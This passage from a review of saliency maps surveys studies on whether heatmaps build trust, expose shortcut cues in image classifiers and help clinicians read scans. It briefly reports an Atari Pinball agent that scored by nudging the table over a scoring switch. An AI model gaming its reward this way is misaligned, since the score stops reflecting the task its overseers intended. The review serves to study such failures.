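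Worryingly, the students gave the least trust to classifications from the most accurate network, because its maps looked noisy. Protective training, with or without blurring, had lowered accuracy from about 90% to about 80% on ordinary pictures from both of the study's image collections, one of clothing and one of animals and vehicles. The two networks with protective training resist deliberate attacks much better, but none of the study's questions were about attacks.

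Experiments with text have had similar results. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words increased people's trust in the machine's predictions, even when the words were chosen at random. In Huber and colleagues' study, however, adding maps did not significantly change people's satisfaction with the videos. A map can therefore raise trust without being informative, but it doesn't always do so.

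### Do automatic scores predict human performance?

Researchers often compare attribution methods using scores computed without human participants. Nguyen and colleagues checked three common scores against the decisions of the people in their study. The pointing game records whether the map's brightest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the box and the map's bright region by the total area they cover. The third score draws a box around the bright region and counts the map as correct if that box and the human box have an intersection over union above 0.5.

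For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, it was close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the map missed most of the object, which makes sense because they could still see the object in the photograph.

The weak correlations may have other causes. Nguyen and colleagues calculated them only for photographs that the network had labelled correctly. Some combinations of photograph and map had as few as two viewers, which made the measure of human accuracy noisy. All three scores also measure plausibility. The study did not include deletion and insertion scores, which are intended to measure faithfulness.

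For SARFA, an automatic score and human performance agreed. Its maps matched the pieces that strong players had marked as important, and they also helped weaker players solve puzzles. The score measured whether the maps showed the important pieces, which is what the players needed to know. But to judge a label such as "lorikeet", people need to know whether the bird has the right markings, and a score for finding the bird doesn't measure that.

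### Sketches and named concepts

Some newer methods are meant to add the meaning that a heatmap lacks. *SketchXplain* turns a photograph into a line drawing that emphasises the features associated with the model's answer. Its main experiment used faces and a classifier for six expressions, such as "angry" and "surprised". In 72 trials, 176 participants saw a picture for a fraction of a second, as little as one thirtieth, and named the expression it showed.

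People read plain saliency maps worst of all the pictures tested, and more time did not help. They read sketches much better, and at the shortest duration even better than the original photograph, perhaps because a photograph contains too much detail to take in so quickly. Adding the highlighted parts of the photograph to the saliency map made it easier to read.

These results concern how well a picture communicates a label, which the paper distinguishes from understanding the AI. A heatmap with no face behind it is also a weak comparison, since people normally see the map laid over the image. The software adjusts each sketch to resemble both the photograph and the model's answer, so if the classifier calls a neutral face "angry", the sketch may look angrier than the face. People would read the label correctly, but the drawing could make a mistake look justified. An experiment on whether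 sketches help people catch errors would test this, but *SketchXplain* leaves it for future work.

*ConEx*, which maps nameable concepts such as "yellow beak", adds words to the heatmap. Elisha and colleagues report that it surpasses earlier methods on both human interpretability and automatic tests. The words could help in a case like the lorikeet, because a person can check whether the image shows a "blue head". They would help less with dog breeds if the person doesn't know which markings belong to which breed.

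### Why the results differ

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) compared attribution methods on three tasks and found that their usefulness varied widely between them. Much of this variation depends on what the person doesn't already know. In the Ms. Pac-Man clip with the cherry, people could see every object but did not know which ones mattered to the agent, and a map shows them. A chess player looking for a move is in a similar position. A map that shows where the dog is adds little for someone trying to tell two breeds apart, because they can already see the dog.

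How much a map can help also depends on how hard the prediction is. Maps can't improve predictions that people already get right, and may not help with those that nearly everyone gets wrong. In pilot tests, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people could easily predict the output when the network's score was high, but could hardly predict it when the score was close to the threshold for detection. They therefore used photographs with scores in between, where maps were most likely to make a difference. The 5.6-point effect they found might have been smaller with randomly chosen photographs.

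Another cause is how often the model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' participants tended to accept more labels when they had an explanation, except for those shown the heatmap of the eye-catching object. Suppose maps make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong. If 80 of every 100 labels are right, people accept eight more right labels and two more wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by six points. If only a third of the labels are right, as in Nguyen and colleagues' mixed test, the same increase in acceptance lowers accuracy by about three points.

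This could partly explain why Grad-CAM helped on the weighted ImageNet photographs but not in the mixed test. It can't fully explain the difference, because people who saw the heatmap of the eye-catching object also did well on the weighted photographs, although they rejected labels more often than the others.

The same arithmetic matters more as classifiers improve. When a model is right 95% of the time, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy, even a map with no connection to the model. But people will also accept more of the model's errors in the remaining 5% of cases, where their judgement is most needed. A study that reports only average accuracy on typical images can therefore make a map seem helpful when it has only made people more likely to agree with the model. Reporting results separately for right and wrong outputs would reveal the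 difference.

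## Can maps reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue?

Accuracy scores are a poor way to find shortcuts, because a cue that predicts the label in the training data usually also predicts it in test data collected in the same way. Saliency maps have exposed several shortcuts that accuracy scores missed. Researchers have tested whether maps do this reliably by deliberately introducing faults.

### Snow, a copyright tag and letters on X-rays

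Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs with LIME maps, and answered again.

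| Answer | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

If students who changed their answers were equally likely to switch towards or away from snow, a shift this one-sided would occur less than once in 400 tries, however the individual answers moved. But the test has the same weakness as Greydanus and colleagues' student survey, because everyone saw the photographs twice and there was no comparison group that did so without maps. Snow was also an easy cue to guess, since twelve students named it from the photographs alone and both of the model's errors suggested it.

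*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. The paper compares a neural network with an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The older classifier's average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 12 points lower overall but only about one point lower for horses (80.5 against 81.6). Its relevance maps for horses were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

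The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing photographs. The older classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its photograph, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they added the tag. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

The same paper describes an agent that played Atari Pinball at a superhuman level. Its saliency maps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers looked at its games and saw that it nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch.

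DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks as several recent papers had done, with 408 COVID-positive chest X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US institution. Any difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

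The maps came from a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here negative X-rays from the training data. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the model relied on the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

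They also tested position. Shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images, and moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from example images and are not averages, but the random patches make it unlikely that the editing itself caused the changes.

Researchers could also have reached this finding without the maps. The drop in performance at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and simply averaging the images in each collection made the different letters visible. Good results at other hospitals would not have ruled out shortcuts, because some, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, can work there as well.

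### Sorting many maps into groups

A person who looks at maps one at a time can easily miss a cue that appears in only some images. If a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, someone who checks five at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag. With 20 photographs, the chance is about 1%. If only one photograph in a hundred had a tag, someone who checked 100 would still miss it more than a third of the time.

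Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to each other and group them by spectral clustering, a method that works on the network of similarities.
4. Look for a jump in the eigenvalues, numbers that summarise this network. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger.
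5. Inspect the groups.

SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse maps: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also uncovered a fault in the neural network, which used padding as evidence of an aeroplane. The software had padded photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels at their borders, which usually produced plain blue strips in photographs of aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

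The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, which is good evidence that grouping the maps is useful. A person still has to interpret the groups and decide which are faults, although the researchers say that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies without human interaction. Relying on a hurdle, for example, is less obviously a mistake than relying on a copyright tag.

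### Planting faults

Published cases in which maps revealed a fault don't show how often maps miss one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and checked what the maps showed.

| Fault | How they planted it | Effect on the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put all birds against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Highlighted the background |
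| Wrong labels | Switched 10% of the training labels | Looked much like maps from a network trained with the right labels |
| Lost weights | Replaced learned weights with random ones, starting at the top layer | Barely changed for guided backpropagation and similar methods |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave networks pictures unlike their training images | Often looked like maps from a network trained on such pictures |

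A visual check can be misleading, as the last row shows. For pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had a structural similarity of 0.70, although the maps' pixel rankings were essentially unrelated.

In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's labels and one of three kinds of map (gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients), and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3, respectively. For a model trained with wrong labels they were 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly said they rated it low because its answers were visibly wrong. They rejected the model with lost weights and the model shown unfamiliar images for the same reason.

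For the model with the misleading background, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 across the three kinds of map. Most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, though some still recommended the model. The paper's abstract says people failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems too harsh for this fault, since the medians for two of the three kinds of map were two points lower than for the sound model. But everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models without them.

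Zhou and colleagues raise a different objection. They found that a network trained on the bird and dog pictures could reach high accuracy on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. A correct map therefore need not highlight only the background.

### When the user does not suspect the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user, unlike the researchers in the 2020 experiment, does not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and recognise dog breeds. In the training images for the faulty networks, one class appeared with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

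To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class linked to that cue. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

They compared maps using structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays, where an "ideal" map highlights only the cue:

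| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty network, image with blur, against the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sound network, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty (tag) and sound networks, ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

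The maps were fairly good at revealing the tag but poor at revealing the blur. They also produced false alarms, because maps from the sound network highlighted the tag almost as much as maps from the faulty network. For dog breeds, the sound network's gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A tag has sharp edges, and some methods highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned.

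The last row represents a user who happens to look only at images without the tag. Three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks, but a user with only one network can't compare its maps with those of a sound network. Binder and colleagues pointed out that noise lowers structural similarity, so noise may also partly explain the low scores.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog breed classifiers from 1 to 5. They told only some participants that the model might rely on a misleading cue. The study included SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training images, and concept scores. Concept scores measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that someone has named and illustrated with examples. The table gives the median ratings.

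| Aid | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Among people without a warning, though, maps lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a drop reported as statistically significant, and left the sound model's rating at 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral, so many of these users would probably not have stopped the faulty model from going into use.

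The paper concludes that maps can confirm a model's reliance on a visible cue the user already suspects, but are unreliable for finding a cue the user does not suspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the second conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

### Why a tag shows up and blur does not

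Maps are better at revealing small, separate cues. Suppose a tag adds 10 points to a class's logit and fits under the 64-pixel square used for occlusion. Hiding the tag lowers the logit by 10 points, and hiding anything else has no effect, so the map has one bright patch.

Now suppose the 10 points come from slight blur across the whole photograph, with each part contributing equally. On a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, the square covers about 8% of the area, so it lowers the logit by only about 0.8 points wherever it is placed, and the map is flat. If the software rescales the map so that the highest value is always bright, small differences with other causes will stand out instead.

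The blur in the 2022 study covered only the background, so a perfect map could have marked its location. But a viewer who saw the background highlighted would probably have suspected the scenery rather than its sharpness. A tint or texture is also hard to identify from a map, because it occupies the same pixels as the object it covers.

Methods that divide the image into pieces can fail even earlier, at the segmentation step. Adebayo and colleagues tested this step in a method that searches for concepts automatically, and found that it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of their planted features and found that only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently with visibility. They note that users need the most help with the cues that are hardest to see.

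A clear highlight on a saliency map exposes a wrong cue only if the viewer knows that the model shouldn't rely on that region. The hint pixels in the Atari study were easy to question because they were not part of the game. On a chest X-ray, a highlighted diaphragm might look reasonable to an engineer, but a radiologist would know that it is not a usual place to look for COVID-19.

### How to check a suspected shortcut

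The successful cases and the planted faults suggest a procedure that uses maps to find suspects and edits to test them.

1. **Try the method on a known fault.** Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on a model that must use a planted feature. If the map misses a planted blur, a clean map of the real model says little about blur.
2. **Make many maps.** They should cover the model's errors as well as its correct answers, and grouping them can bring out rare patterns.
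3. **State a hypothesis that could fail.** It should name the cue, the class it favours and what will happen to the output when the cue appears or disappears.
4. **Edit the cue in both directions.** Remove it from images that have it and add it to images that don't, and make similar edits that leave the cue alone.
5. **Measure the change over many images.** Report how often the label switches, or how far the logit moves, for the real edits and the comparison edits.

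Suppose many saliency maps for "Pomeranian" highlight a lawn. To test whether a lawn makes the network more likely to label other breeds as Pomeranians, a researcher could take 200 photographs of other breeds and put a lawn behind each dog. If 180 labels switch to "Pomeranian", the network seems to rely on the lawn. But if 170 also switch when the new background is a beach, the cause is probably the replacement of the background, not the lawn.

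The comparison edits matter because any alteration may make a photograph unlike the network's training images. An edit may also fail to remove the cue, as when a generative model paints snow back behind a husky. If the output doesn't change, the network may be using a second copy of the cue elsewhere in the image.

Some cues, such as sharpness, have no specific location in an image, so detecting them requires tests that don't start from a saliency map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that are each trained to detect one kind of cue. If such a detector can tell COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method shows which shortcuts a model could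 exploit. To learn whether a given model relies on sharpness, one would still have to change the sharpness of some images and check whether the model's predictions change.

### Shortcuts in current vision models

Most of the studies above used convolutional networks from before 2020. Newer work extends the search to vision transformers and tries to reduce manual inspection. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticizes most earlier analyses for examining images one at a time without statistical tests, and instead compares maps across a whole dataset.

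Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, build on that method and keep the differences between images. In photographs of water birds and land birds, for example, the suspected shortcut is the background. Their method uses three networks: the one under examination, one trained to recognise the background, and one trained to recognise the birds on data in which birds and backgrounds are roughly balanced. It divides each network's map into a grid and ranks the squares. If the examined network's ranking still resembles the background network's after accounting for the third network's, the examined network may be using the background.

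Achara and colleagues then group these patterns, much as SpRAy groups maps. On five datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers, the groups had different error rates and helped identify images the model was likely to get wrong. The method needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it can only locate shortcuts that someone already suspects. Its maps also need careful reading, because a square can score highly when both networks give it less importance than expected.

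*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for wrong cues without specifying them in advance. It looks inside a vision transformer for features that contribute to a class but rarely occur with it in less biased data. In a model trained on ImageNet, it found that graffiti contributed to the class "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird". Earlier work had found both shortcuts, which supports the method but doesn't show that it can find new ones.

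*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a model's errors to parts of its training images. The researchers put a coloured patch in the corner of some training pictures of dogs, then showed the model pictures of ships with the same patch. The more dog pictures contained the patch, the more of the maps' brightest pixels fell inside it. The patch was small, visible and known in advance, which is the kind of cue that older methods also find most easily.

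People can't see some other shortcuts in the images. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces left by image compression and camera settings. They re-saved ImageNet photographs so that each class tended to have its own compression settings, then trained networks on them. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same link. Weaker links of this kind already exist in ordinary training data.

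Stojnić and colleagues measured the effect of image compression on a network by editing images, without using saliency maps. They labelled each test photograph using the photographs that the network rated most similar to it. In one condition, photographs of the correct class shared the test photograph's compression settings, and in the other, photographs of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how large the effect is, even though a person may see no difference between the images.

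## Do maps help clinicians who read scans with AI?

Developers of medical AI often show a heatmap beside each prediction so that clinicians can catch the model's mistakes. Radiologists know where a disease should appear, so they ought to notice when a model has relied on a letter at the edge of an X-ray instead of the lungs. This safeguard can work only if maps look different when the model is wrong and clinicians change their decisions in response.

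### Do the maps point at the disease?

In 2022, Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten common conditions. These included lung lesions and enlarged hearts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. The team concluded that maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

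In 2026, saliency maps still located findings on chest X-rays much less accurately than radiologists did. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, they used the pointing game to check whether the brightest point on a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. The point was inside the area for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time.

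The maps' hit rate depended heavily on the kind of finding. The convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. A heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a map can hit it without being precise.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and one with boxes around pneumonia. They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the map's brightest pixels cover the marked area and little else, and is 1 for a perfect map. Because these abnormalities tend to appear in predictable positions, they also averaged the marked areas from other patients and used the resulting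 picture as a comparison map for every X-ray.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (a smoothed version of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average picture for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI was a significantly better guide to a patient's disease than the average picture, which did not depend on the patient.

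XRAI had a different fault in that its maps changed too little when Arun and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps from before and after were more alike than maps of two different patients normally are. Guided backpropagation passed this test, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' version. Both results depend on structural similarity, the measure that Binder and colleagues criticised, so the pass is weak evidence for guided backpropagation.

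Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier twice and compared the two sets of maps. For collapsed lungs, the structural similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for two networks trained to mark the disease. The last figure probably overstates how well those networks agree, because collapsed lungs fill a small part of the image and two mostly blank pictures look alike. Two equally accurate classifiers can also use different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Even so, a hospital that retrained its classifier could find that the maps had changed for no reason a clinician could see.

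Three-dimensional scans are even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 maps from a convolutional classifier. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

The maps did better in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021), which tracked the eyes of five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gazes about as well as the radiologists' gazes matched one another. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, and the analysis did not separate one disease from another, so a map could score well without locating a particular finding.

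None of these tests measures faithfulness. If a classifier recognised collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly on them. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* found that on tissue images, Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with the areas pathologists marked, but SHAP scored best on faithfulness.

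### Lesion markers and saliency maps

The networks that did best in Arun and colleagues' comparison had learned from X-rays on which people had marked the disease, and they predict where the disease is rather than explain a classifier's output. A saliency map scores pixels by their influence on a classifier's label, such as "pneumonia", and the classifier may have learned only from such labels.

Saliency maps and lesion markers both appear as a coloured patch on a scan, so it is easy to credit one with the benefits of the other. A radiologist can check a lesion marker by looking at the marked spot. But if a separate classifier makes the diagnosis, an accurate marker doesn't show how the classifier reached it, and the classifier could still be relying on a hospital tag. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to mark disease whenever the aim is to locate it.

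### Can a map warn that the model is wrong?

Clinicians often rate maps favourably. In *PulmoX-Net*, they rated 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays for clinical plausibility, giving an average of 4.39 out of 5. But the model had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so the ratings don't show whether clinicians would find its maps less plausible when it was wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues tested exactly this, using a calculation instead of human readers. They divided the share of a map's total that falls on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. For example, if the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the total, the result is 1.5. They then asked how often a correct positive finding would score higher than a wrong one if one picked a pair at random, where guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they did the same with the model's decision margin, which is how far its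 logit lies from the threshold for reporting a disease. These are the results for the convolutional network:

| Hospital | Concentration of the map on the chest | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

In Hanoi, where the maps did best, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half of these findings with the most concentrated maps lowered the false share to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the largest margins lowered it to 42.1%.

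Combining map concentration with the model's confidence did not help detect errors. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong once the researchers had accounted for the model's confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. A rule fitted at the training hospital therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues add that, in networks that average their feature maps before the final layer, the class activation map is just the class score spread over the image, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision.

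Their measure is crude, because a map that highlights the wrong lung gets as good a score as one that highlights the correct lung. A radiologist might notice that mistake, but studies with human readers are needed to find out whether radiologists do so in practice.

### Does showing a map change the diagnosis?

To isolate the effect of a map, a study has to compare AI advice accompanied by a map with the same advice alone. Many studies only compare readers who have AI with readers who don't. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. But seeing the same images again could by itself make them faster, and the maps may also have revealed what the model had found. Including a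 few meaningless maps would help to show whether any coloured patch has the same effect. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) included ten random maps for this purpose among the 160 images that three radiologists judged.

Novak (2026) tested a commercial tool that lists abnormalities on head CT scans and marks their location. With the tool, readers caught more of the critical abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. The readers received the list and the marks together, so the study can't show what the marks added.

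*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) did separate the two. Its 125 participants were radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each read the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions and decided whether the patient had a bleed inside the skull: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

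Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. Annotations made them less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. The annotations did not shorten reading time.

This is good evidence for annotating a scan when the AI is usually right, because anything that encourages clinicians to agree with it then tends to raise average accuracy. But it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from heatmaps that miss the lesion as often as those Arun and colleagues tested.

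Rejecting good advice seems to be common. In *Calibrating Reliance*, over 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and failing to use it was more common and more harmful than relying on it too much.

Explanations have done little to protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), recommendations from a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports that 50% of physicians trusted false AI diagnoses, and that heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other kind of explanation. Physicians did best with a box around the suspected area and a written report,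 but 32% of the diagnoses they made with this aid were still false. Each physician saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per type of explanation, so some of these differences may be due to the cases rather than the explanations.

In a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists often looked at the heatmap, frequently before looking at the AI's suggestion, but their decisions still followed the suggestion. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right 78% of the time, and when it was wrong, they were wrong 72% of the time. The size of their errors did not differ significantly between groups given different kinds of support.

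Explanations may work better if they prompt readers to look at the scan again. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* compared chest X-ray explanations that readers could verify against the image with ones that were hard to verify. When the AI was wrong, readers with verifiable explanations looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often, and were less likely to accept its answer without checking. They also rejected more wrong answers, but the researchers treat that difference only as context, so it is not yet clear that the extra checking prevents mistakes.

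### Experience and reading time

Less experienced readers may gain more from a mark on the scan because they are less sure where to look. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice with arrows on four cases and without arrows on four others. Physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from the annotated advice when it was correct, and novices found the annotations especially useful. The arrows were simple annotations of the relevant area, not saliency maps. The study used them because existing clinical systems typically do.

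Experience doesn't explain all the variation between readers. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes research in which AI made some radiologists better and others worse. The research was about AI assistance in general, but it is a reason for map studies to report results for each reader as well as the average.

Maps can also take up time. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), trainee eye doctors used heatmaps to look for signs of macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. With the heatmaps on, their accuracy held steady and they saved little time. They asked for two or three main points of interest, with a reason for each, instead of a general heatmap. After a period with the heatmaps, one group improved from 2.9 to 4.4 correct diagnoses per minute when reading unaided, which suggests that they had learned where to look. The increase was not quite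 statistically significant (p = 0.065), and practice may explain part of it.

### Does medicine need explanations?

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods can't deliver what their supporters promise for decisions about individual patients. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that a clinician often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and falls back on intuition. A related criticism is that medicine already uses drugs that trials have shown to work but whose mechanism nobody knows, and that AI should have to meet the same standard. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues add that explanations made after the fact can create a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding".

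Cinà and colleagues reply that explanation complements testing. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial begins. They reject the comparison with drugs because hospitals already restrict some equipment, such as X-ray machines, to specialists who understand how it can fail. They note that doctors also misread p-values, and that nobody proposes abandoning significance testing for that reason.

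However, they largely accept the objection for images. When a map highlights a kidney, the viewer can't know whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Their strongest argument for explaining individual predictions is about health records, where an input such as a patient's glucose level has a clear meaning by itself.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi also wants to use explanations to audit and monitor AI systems. DeGrave and colleagues used maps this way when they traced COVID-19 predictions to letters on X-rays. An auditor can examine many maps and then edit images to test a suspicion, which a clinician with one patient and one map can't do.

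A validation result from one hospital may not hold at another. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the training hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well by likelihood of fluid, so the main fault was a threshold that did not suit Stanford's X-rays. A heatmap would not have revealed this fault, which the researchers found by testing the network on local X-rays that radiologists had already labelled.

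## Can people correct a model by marking where it should look?

When a saliency map for "Pomeranian" highlights the lawn, a person can mark the lawn as a region that should not affect the answer. This adds information to the training label, which gives only the breed. Explanation-guided training uses such marks to change what a model learns. Greydanus and colleagues suggested in 2018 that insights from maps might guide agents, and by then methods of this kind already existed for classifiers. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used models that are small by today's standards, but methods from 2025 and 2026 still follow the same basic designs.

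### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for large gradients in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one image is:

loss = −log p(right label) + λ × Σ over marked pixels of (∂/∂pixel of Σ log p(class))²

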